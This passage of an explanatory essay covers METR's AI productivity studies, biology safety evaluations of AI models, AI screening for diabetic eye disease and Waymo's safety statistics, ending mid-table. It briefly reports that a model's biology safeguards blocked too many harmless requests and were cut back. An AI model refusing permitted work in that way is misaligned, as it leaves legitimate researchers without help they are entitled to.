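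The halving is invented, and the data METR released offers only indirect evidence about the real figure. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the developers' forecasts to check whether AI saved more time on the tasks where they expected it to. AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, 5 percent on the others, and 6 percent across the whole sample. It saved an estimated 25 percent for the developer it helped most.

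Developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the trial understated the savings from AI because developers withheld some tasks. But if the withheld third had resembled the submitted tasks with high expected savings, including them would have changed the estimate from −4 percent to only about −7 percent. The correction would be much larger only if the withheld tasks were more extreme than any group of tasks in the data. That is plausible, since developers were willing to submit the milder ones, but the trial can't confirm it.

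TFD also roughly estimated that the overall speed-up would be about 20 percent if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones were near the top of the observed range. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and says the estimate isn't a best guess. The one-hour threshold was chosen partly because it produced a larger difference, and the analysis gives no margins of error, so the gap between 12 and 5 percent could be partly chance. Most importantly, reanalysing the data can't show how much AI would have helped with tasks that developers never submitted.

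### What METR has measured since

METR has tried several other approaches, and each leaves out something different. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has the opposite selection problem to the trial. It covers 5,305 records of seven METR staff members using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff spent. By this measure, AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast.

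Those transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so METR treats the result as a soft upper bound. For example, someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast over the whole day. The model's time estimates were also usually longer than the staff's own. On the other hand, the person with the largest time saving had more than two agents running at once on average, a benefit that a trial of one task at a time can miss. The trial and the transcripts describe different people doing different work, so they don't give lower and upper limits for the same speedup.

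AI also changes which tasks people do. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) distinguishes between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work. METR expects the increase in value to fall between the two speed-ups. For example, a researcher might spend half an hour using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is 20 times as fast, but if the dashboard wasn't worth building by hand, it may add little value.

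METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The tasks withheld from the trial are unlikely to explain all of the difference between a threefold speed-up and the trial's 4 percent. Even if AI had cut the time on those tasks to zero, they would have to make up about 65 percent of working hours to account for it. The survey is also more recent than the trial, and its speed figure can include work that nobody would have done without AI.

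There are also good reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown among a different group of developers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly the first trial's participants had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

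In November 2026, METR tried a design that prevents participants from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

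Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for avoiding the earlier trial. But this means the 1.8 is a gain over an older model, so it can't be compared with the trials' estimates of the gain over no AI. It also comes from a pilot with a single task, which METR chose and whose result is easy to measure. A developer's ordinary work includes many tasks that are harder to score, and the speed-up on those could be larger or smaller.

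## Biology safety tests: written questions and laboratory work

AI developers usually want their models to score well, but they hope for low scores on tests of dangerous biology, because a low score suggests that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. They worry particularly about novices, who far outnumber trained virologists. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

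Most biology safety tests consist of written questions and leave out laboratory work, mainly because laboratory work takes too long. A large laboratory trial in 2025 needed a team of four for more than a year, but a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Cost is a less important reason. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR (2026) compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of written questions.

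### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of written questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which ask about practical laboratory problems, such as what to do when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties.

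A model can outscore experts on this test and still get most of the answers wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1 percent on the questions without images. A model that scored 40 percent on those questions would nearly double the experts' score but still get three in five wrong. A novice probably wouldn't notice a wrong answer, though an expert might.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and some developers leave out more. Beam's developers excluded the 172 of 279 questions that need images, so their result covers 38 percent of the test. The full score would be 62 percentage points higher if all the excluded questions were answered correctly than if none were. The developers acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to the full test, and that even the full test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

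### Ruling a danger out

Suppose a novice needs both correct advice and laboratory skill to complete a dangerous project, and can get the advice only from a model. If the model gives correct advice to 5 percent of novices, at most 5 percent can succeed, however skilled they are. If it gives correct advice to 95 percent, anywhere from 0 to 95 percent could succeed, depending on their skill.

A low score on the written questions can therefore help rule out a danger, but a high score can't show that the danger exists. Leaving out laboratory work did little harm while models failed the written questions, because evaluators could conclude, without testing novices in the laboratory, that few would succeed. Once models pass, evaluators need to know how novices do in the laboratory to judge the danger.

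According to METR, developers could once cite models doing worse than experts in biology as evidence of low risk, but models now beat experts on most of the written tests. Similarly, by early 2026 METR's software tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models.

Even when a model fails a test, the result supports a claim of safety only if the real task requires what the questions test. A model that can't answer a specialist's hardest question might still help a beginner with easier ones. The beginner might also find the missing answer in a video. And if a model scores low because it refuses to answer or because the testers prompted it badly, the score is little evidence of what it could do for a determined user.

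### The novice trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured some of the excluded laboratory work directly. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

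Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each, on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a harmless stand-in virus that, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

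The main outcome was success on all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded, as did 5 of the 76 without it. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours AI. The percentages for tasks other than cell culture are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
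|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. For the core tasks, the interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial was designed for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

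The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points, for which the interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes both the gain of about 22 points that the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point gain that a group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. So the trial is good evidence that these models didn't enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks, but weak evidence against a doubling of a small success rate, which would still matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

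AI looked more helpful at the individual steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for all but one, the final step of molecular cloning. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The results for the steps aren't independent, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

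The trial also excluded steps that would make a real attempt harder. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the people who used AI most weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

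### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

An obvious explanation for these results is that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which is consistent with this explanation. In molecular cloning, 56 of the 60 AI-group participants who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Most of them seem to have known what to do but failed to carry it out in the lab.

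Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found a different pattern. Many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 participants, 27 used the wrong components in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did.

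By this count, 31 of the 48 failures involved a wrong decision that a participant could have got right at a computer, before any laboratory work. Those 31 people might have failed at the bench anyway, but the count is still a counterexample to the idea that failures concentrate in the excluded part. Much of what went wrong was advice, which the written tests cover. Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently gave incorrect answers on this task.

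This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because a developer can fix bad advice more easily than a novice's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. If better advice had got all 60 participants past the decision, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32 percent of the whole AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

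Finding out would take a new trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, so any trial of this length may be out of date when it ends.

### What developers conclude

Anthropic's system cards use two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

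In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two levels. In September, it did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the existing biology safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1.

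The wording for CB-1 changed slightly over those months. In June and July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the models as having the capability, which is a reasonable precaution after a model passes written tests. In September it judged that the model had the capability, a stronger claim that written questions alone can't establish. Anthropic's assessment also included evaluations run by people, but the 2025 novice trial tested much older models and found no significant effect on the main outcome.

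The novice trial is even weaker evidence about CB-2, which concerns experts. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Anthropic therefore has to rely on other tests and on judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision, found that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "short of CB-2" may have changed meaning during the year.

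Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many of the tests, which made it difficult to use them to rule the danger out. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, Anthropic had begun to put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but relied on some judgement to do so.

### Is a pass a warning?

The best argument for treating a pass as a warning is that proof could take too long. METR points out that safeguards probably take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a serious effect will be late. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards after release, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Written scores also still give some information about danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison,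 Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions are no longer very informative, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

However, forecasters had expected the trial to find a much larger effect than it did, and METR concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from the written tests. Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

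False alarms also hinder people doing legitimate biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original safeguards were far too broad, though it doesn't show that the remaining ones are unnecessary.

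A pass seems enough reason to add safeguards and run a trial, but not to announce that novices can now build viruses. Anthropic's arrangement is a reasonable compromise between the two risks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

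Developers can also bring written tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. Existing tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which can be clearer than what scientists usually see. The new tasks cover more of the judgement that laboratory work requires, but none of them involves physical laboratory work.

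## Screening for diabetic eye disease: the images a system declines to read

Some AI systems exclude cases themselves by giving no answer when the input looks unsuitable. Medical screening is a good place to study this because a doctor can still examine the patients who got no answer and find out what the system left out.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a specialist or an AI system checks the images for signs of disease.

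The accuracy of such a test is measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If sensitivity is low, the test misses people who may then lose their sight, while low specificity leads to unnecessary trips to an eye doctor.

A test can return a third result, "ungradable", when an image is too dark, blurred or obstructed to read. Since this result is neither right nor wrong, researchers often leave these patients out of both figures.

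### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough, and a second looks for retinopathy that is more than mild.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites, with funding from the manufacturer. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and got four hours of training. If the software rejected the images, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more. Professional photographers then took more detailed pictures, and a specialist reading centre graded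 these without knowing IDx-DR's results.

Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. Forty of those had no grade from the reading centre, which leaves 852:

| IDx-DR result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

The accuracy figures use only the first two rows. Sensitivity was 173 out of 198, or 87.4 percent, and specificity was 556 out of 621, or 89.5 percent. The paper's headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 percent, come from a statistical model. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 people, or 96.1 percent.

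How much the bottom row matters depends on what happens to those 33 people. If the ten with disease count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83.2 percent. But the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), tells clinics to retest or refer any patient who gets no result, and warns that they may have vision-threatening disease. If all 33 go to an eye doctor, sensitivity is 88.0 percent and specificity is 86.3 percent. Leaving them out therefore makes little difference to sensitivity in a clinic that follows the instructions, provided that its patients keep their appointments. Some probably won't, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should.

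The 40 people without a reference grade could matter more. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming that the reading centre would have contradicted IDx-DR every time. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7 percent, and the lower confidence limit is 76.7 percent, still above the 75 percent that the trial had to rule out. The 80.7 percent implies that IDx-DR had cleared about 16 of the 40. If the ten people with disease and no result also count as missed, sensitivity is about 77 percent. The lowest sensitivity compatible with the table is 70 percent, but that would require all 40 people to have had the disease and IDx-DR to have detected none of them.

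These recalculations are approximate, partly because the FDA's summary describes the worst case differently and in places divides the 73 excluded people into 35 and 38 instead of 40 and 33. But even a sensitivity of 70 percent compares well with the usual alternative, an ophthalmologist looking directly into the eye. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists using this method had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent.

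### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90 percent. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports an earlier test on 25,326 gradable images from Thai patients, so the accuracy measured there applied only to images good enough to read.

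For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's screening system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set a minimum image quality to keep it accurate. The nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

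Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections made the queues worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

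During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the patient being referred automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients a journey but took up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

People can often read images that an AI system rejects. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening in practice, describes a study in which the AI rejected 36 percent of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist rejected 16 percent. So out of every 100 images screened, the ophthalmologist could read at least 20 that the AI rejected.

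*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, measured the system's accuracy. The system's sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who checked its work, and their specificities were almost identical. So the system matched or beat specialists in ordinary clinics, despite the trouble with rejected images.

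That study itself left out patients whose eyes couldn't be photographed at all. It also reports that 31.5 percent of patients got a referral, but this figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many came from ungradable images alone.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Google's system has since had very good results in India. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked about 1 percent of the photographs from its routine use at Aravind Eye Hospital. Their paper, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, reports a sensitivity of 95.9 percent and a specificity of 94.9 percent for sight-threatening disease.

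IDx-DR did much worse at a diabetes hospital in Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried it on 875 patients and got a result for 555, or 63.4 percent. The staff couldn't get an image for 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228. The European version of IDx-DR sorts patients into four levels of severity. The level it assigned matched the ophthalmologist's for 54.2 percent of patients with a result, but for only 34.2 percent of all patients an ophthalmologist examined.

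Most of IDx-DR's errors were overestimates, and it graded only two patients with severe disease too low. That makes it fairly safe for the patients it can assess, though an overestimate can send someone to a specialist unnecessarily.

Differences in procedure, rather than a failure of the software, probably explain much of the drop from 96.1 to 63.4 percent. Hunfeld and colleagues didn't use eye drops or let staff retake images that the software had rejected. In the American trial, only 64.7 percent of participants completed the imaging at the first attempt, and 23.6 percent needed eye drops to get a result. Without second attempts or eye drops, the American trial might have had about the same coverage as the German hospital. But the patients also differed, since many of those in Germany already had advanced disease.

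The rejection rate also depended on the operator's practice. On a medical student's first day with the camera in the German study, the software rejected 46.9 percent of the patients' images. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a 196-day break the rate rose to 18.8 percent.

Removing people before calculating coverage can hide how often a system fails to get a gradable image. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, began with 1,589 participants and dropped 232 because of eye conditions that prevented good images. Of the remaining 1,357, 88.3 percent had at least one gradable eye. If none of the 232 had a gradable eye, the figure for all 1,589 participants was 75.4 percent.

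A system that accepts nearly every image can still miss most cases of a serious condition. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, reports that human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, a clouding of the lens. The AI system rejected only 4 of the 50. It detected only 26.5 percent of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina that can threaten sight. The system's high coverage may not explain why it missed so many cases.

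### Do ungradable images hide more disease?

People with ungradable images are likely to have more disease. Cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs, and both become more common with age and years of diabetes. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, which covers a large British health study, found that people with ungradable images were older and more deprived, and had higher rates of every medical condition it considered.

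Studies that re-examined people the system gave no result mostly found less of a difference than this suggests. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people without a result (30 percent) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24 percent of those with a result. Because the group without a result was so small, the true share in it could be anywhere from about 16 to 49 percent.

A much larger sample comes from a US screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on 799 people who had ungradable images and then a full eye examination within a year. The examinations found severe retinopathy in 0.6 percent, the more advanced proliferative form in 2.6 percent, and macular oedema in 2.9 percent. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in this group than among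 other patients, though milder disease might be. They could include only people who went for the examination, and those who did not go may have been in better or worse health.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested screening by doctors, not AI, using a hand-held camera. For the 412 ungradable images, a proper examination found moderate or worse retinopathy in 3.9 percent, slightly less than the 5.0 percent among all participants. But 37 eyes needed urgent cataract surgery, so for those patients the "ungradable" result was useful even though the test was meant to detect retinopathy.

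*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose images were ungradable at their first screening. At the next screening, 61.6 percent had no retinopathy, 10.0 percent had some, and 28.4 percent still had ungradable images. The share with retinopathy was therefore between 10.0 and 38.4 percent, depending on how many of the people with ungradable images both times had it. Ungradable images affected 7.6 percent of those screened, so this uncertainty changes the estimated rate of retinopathy in the whole population by only about 2 points.

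The clearest counterexample is the German hospital, where staff failed to get images for 10.5 percent of all patients but for 37 percent of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Hunfeld and colleagues tested each factor separately, so the cause could be age, small pupils or earlier laser treatment rather than the retinopathy itself. Whatever the cause, an accuracy figure based only on patients with images leaves out a large share of the most serious cases.

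In ordinary screening programmes, people with ungradable images seem to have serious retinopathy about as often as everyone else, or somewhat more often. In a hospital for people with advanced diabetes, they can have it far more often. These studies don't show how often an AI system would have been wrong if it had been forced to read the images. Disease rates alone can't show this, because the system could also make many mistakes on blurred pictures of healthy eyes.

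Graders also disagree about which images are ungradable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, a study in Kenya, one grader rejected 105 images. A second grader could read 46 of them and found no retinopathy in 74 percent of those, while a third could read 34 and found none in 35 percent. These percentages may differ because the two graders picked different images to read, but a stricter or more lenient first grader would clearly have left a different group of patients' images unread.

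### The risk-coverage curve

Computer scientists call a system that may decline to answer a selective classifier. It gives each case a score, such as its confidence in the answer or the quality of the image, and answers only when the score is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if cases with higher scores are less prone to error, also reduces risk. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage.

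For example, take a system that makes 70 mistakes when it has to answer all of 1,000 cases. Sorted by confidence, the top 500 cases contain 5 mistakes, the next 300 contain 15, the next 150 contain 30 and the last 50 contain 20. The system can then offer any of these combinations:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Mistakes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% |
| 950 | 95% | 50 | 5.3% |
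| 800 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

The system's maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1 percent or 7 percent for the same software. If the confidence scores were random, the error rate would stay around 7 percent however many cases the system declined. So a low error rate at low coverage can come from an accurate system or from one that is good at recognizing its own likely mistakes, and a single point on the curve doesn't show which.

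The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral to a specialist. If a mistake is ten times as bad, and the specialist is always right, the system should decline any case with more than a 10 percent chance of error. Here that means declining the last 200 cases, where the error rates are 20 and 40 percent, and answering the rest. A clinic with no specialist nearby would consider referrals worse and so accept a higher risk of error.

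Innolitics (2022) lists results for a newer version of IDx-DR on 850 people from the 2018 trial. Sensitivity rose from 87.37 to 87.69 percent and specificity from 89.53 to 90.07 percent, while the share of people with a result fell from 96.35 to 95.18 percent. The sensitivity figures are consistent with 173 detected cases out of 198 for the earlier version and 171 out of 195 for the newer one, so sensitivity rose even though the newer version found two fewer people with the disease.

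The trade may have been worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, the new version gave results to ten fewer people and made five fewer mistakes. On balance, half of the results it dropped were wrong, compared with 11 percent of all the old version's results. If all ten people saw an eye doctor, they were probably better off.

A system can also let the clinic choose between declining and answering. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compared IDx-DR with a rival, RetCAD, on 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could analyse 66.7 percent of them. RetCAD scored every patient who had images, 94.3 percent of the total, but marked the images of some eyes in 120 patients as too poor to rely on. The clinic then has both a score and a warning, though a busy clinic may ignore the warning.

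### Unequal effects on different groups

Declining uncertain cases can lower a system's average error rate without making its readings more accurate for some patients. Jones and colleagues, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), showed that declining cases can widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups, and that the widening is easy to overlook because the average improves.

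When a system makes mistakes about one group with high confidence, declining uncertain cases can lower its overall error rate without lowering the rate for that group. For example, a system might make 45 mistakes on 900 people in a large group and 20 on 100 people in a small one. If it declines 100 people in the large group, who account for 40 of its mistakes, and 20 in the small group, who account for only 4, the overall error rate falls from 6.5 to 2.4 percent. The rate falls from 5 to 0.6 percent in the large group but stays at 20 percent in the small one.

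Jones and colleagues also found that letting a system decline cases can work well when it starts out equally accurate for every group. A developer should therefore check each group's accuracy with no cases declined before relying on a threshold for declining to make the system safer.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer, a question Jones and colleagues left for future work. The IDx-DR trial's accuracy figures exclude 34 of 265 Black participants (12.8 percent) and 34 of 557 white participants (6.1 percent). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the people they analysed and those they left out. But these two rates, compared directly, differ by more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the excluded people lacked a reference grade rather than an AI result, so the software may not be responsible for the gap.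 Among the people with both, the trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy.

### Reporting everyone who entered the study

Medical researchers have a standard way to make such omissions visible. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes an explanation of how the researchers handled indeterminate results. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* notes that the 2015 version also recommends a flow diagram, which shows how many people entered the study and how many dropped out at each stage. Abràmoff and colleagues published one, and their counts let anyone recalculate the sensitivity with different assumptions.

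A version for AI, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidelines, which made it hard to judge the studies' quality or compare their results.

AI companies have no comparable checklist for announcing benchmark scores, so what they disclose varies. OpenAI came fairly close to what such a checklist would require when it reported GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, because it listed the tasks it left out. A table like the one for IDx-DR, showing about 357 tasks solved, 120 failed and 23 not run, would have let readers see the worst case immediately. A flow diagram would also have revealed the mismatch in the Remote Labor Index paper's project counts.

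A checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers will count everyone. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of AI screening in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. Flow diagrams also usually start with the people who enrolled. The IDx-DR trial didn't accept people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, so we can't tell from its 900 participants how well the system would work on patients with these symptoms.

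## Driverless cars: safety records within stated operating limits

The company that develops a driverless car decides in advance which roads, areas, weather, speeds and times of day the driving system is designed for. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A company might include city streets and light rain but exclude snow and mountain roads. Within those limits, the system has to handle any situation, including ones its engineers didn't anticipate.

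Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving within specified areas or conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over (National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). These limits change over time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area for Waymo in November 2025, according to a map on the California Public Utilities Commission's website. In August 2026 the commission approved a new passenger safety plan for a further expansion and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

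Waymo's published safety record doesn't cover all the driving its operating limits allow. Its cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, but Waymo compares them with human drivers only on ordinary streets. The record therefore leaves out some driving within the limits, as well as all driving outside them. Even for the driving it covers, it may contain few or no cases of a rare event.

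### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95 percent fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and 3 serious ones instead of 58.

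To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers used police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. An earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

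The researchers also raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities, but without the correction the reduction would still be about 74 percent. They did not correct the human rates for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

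The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
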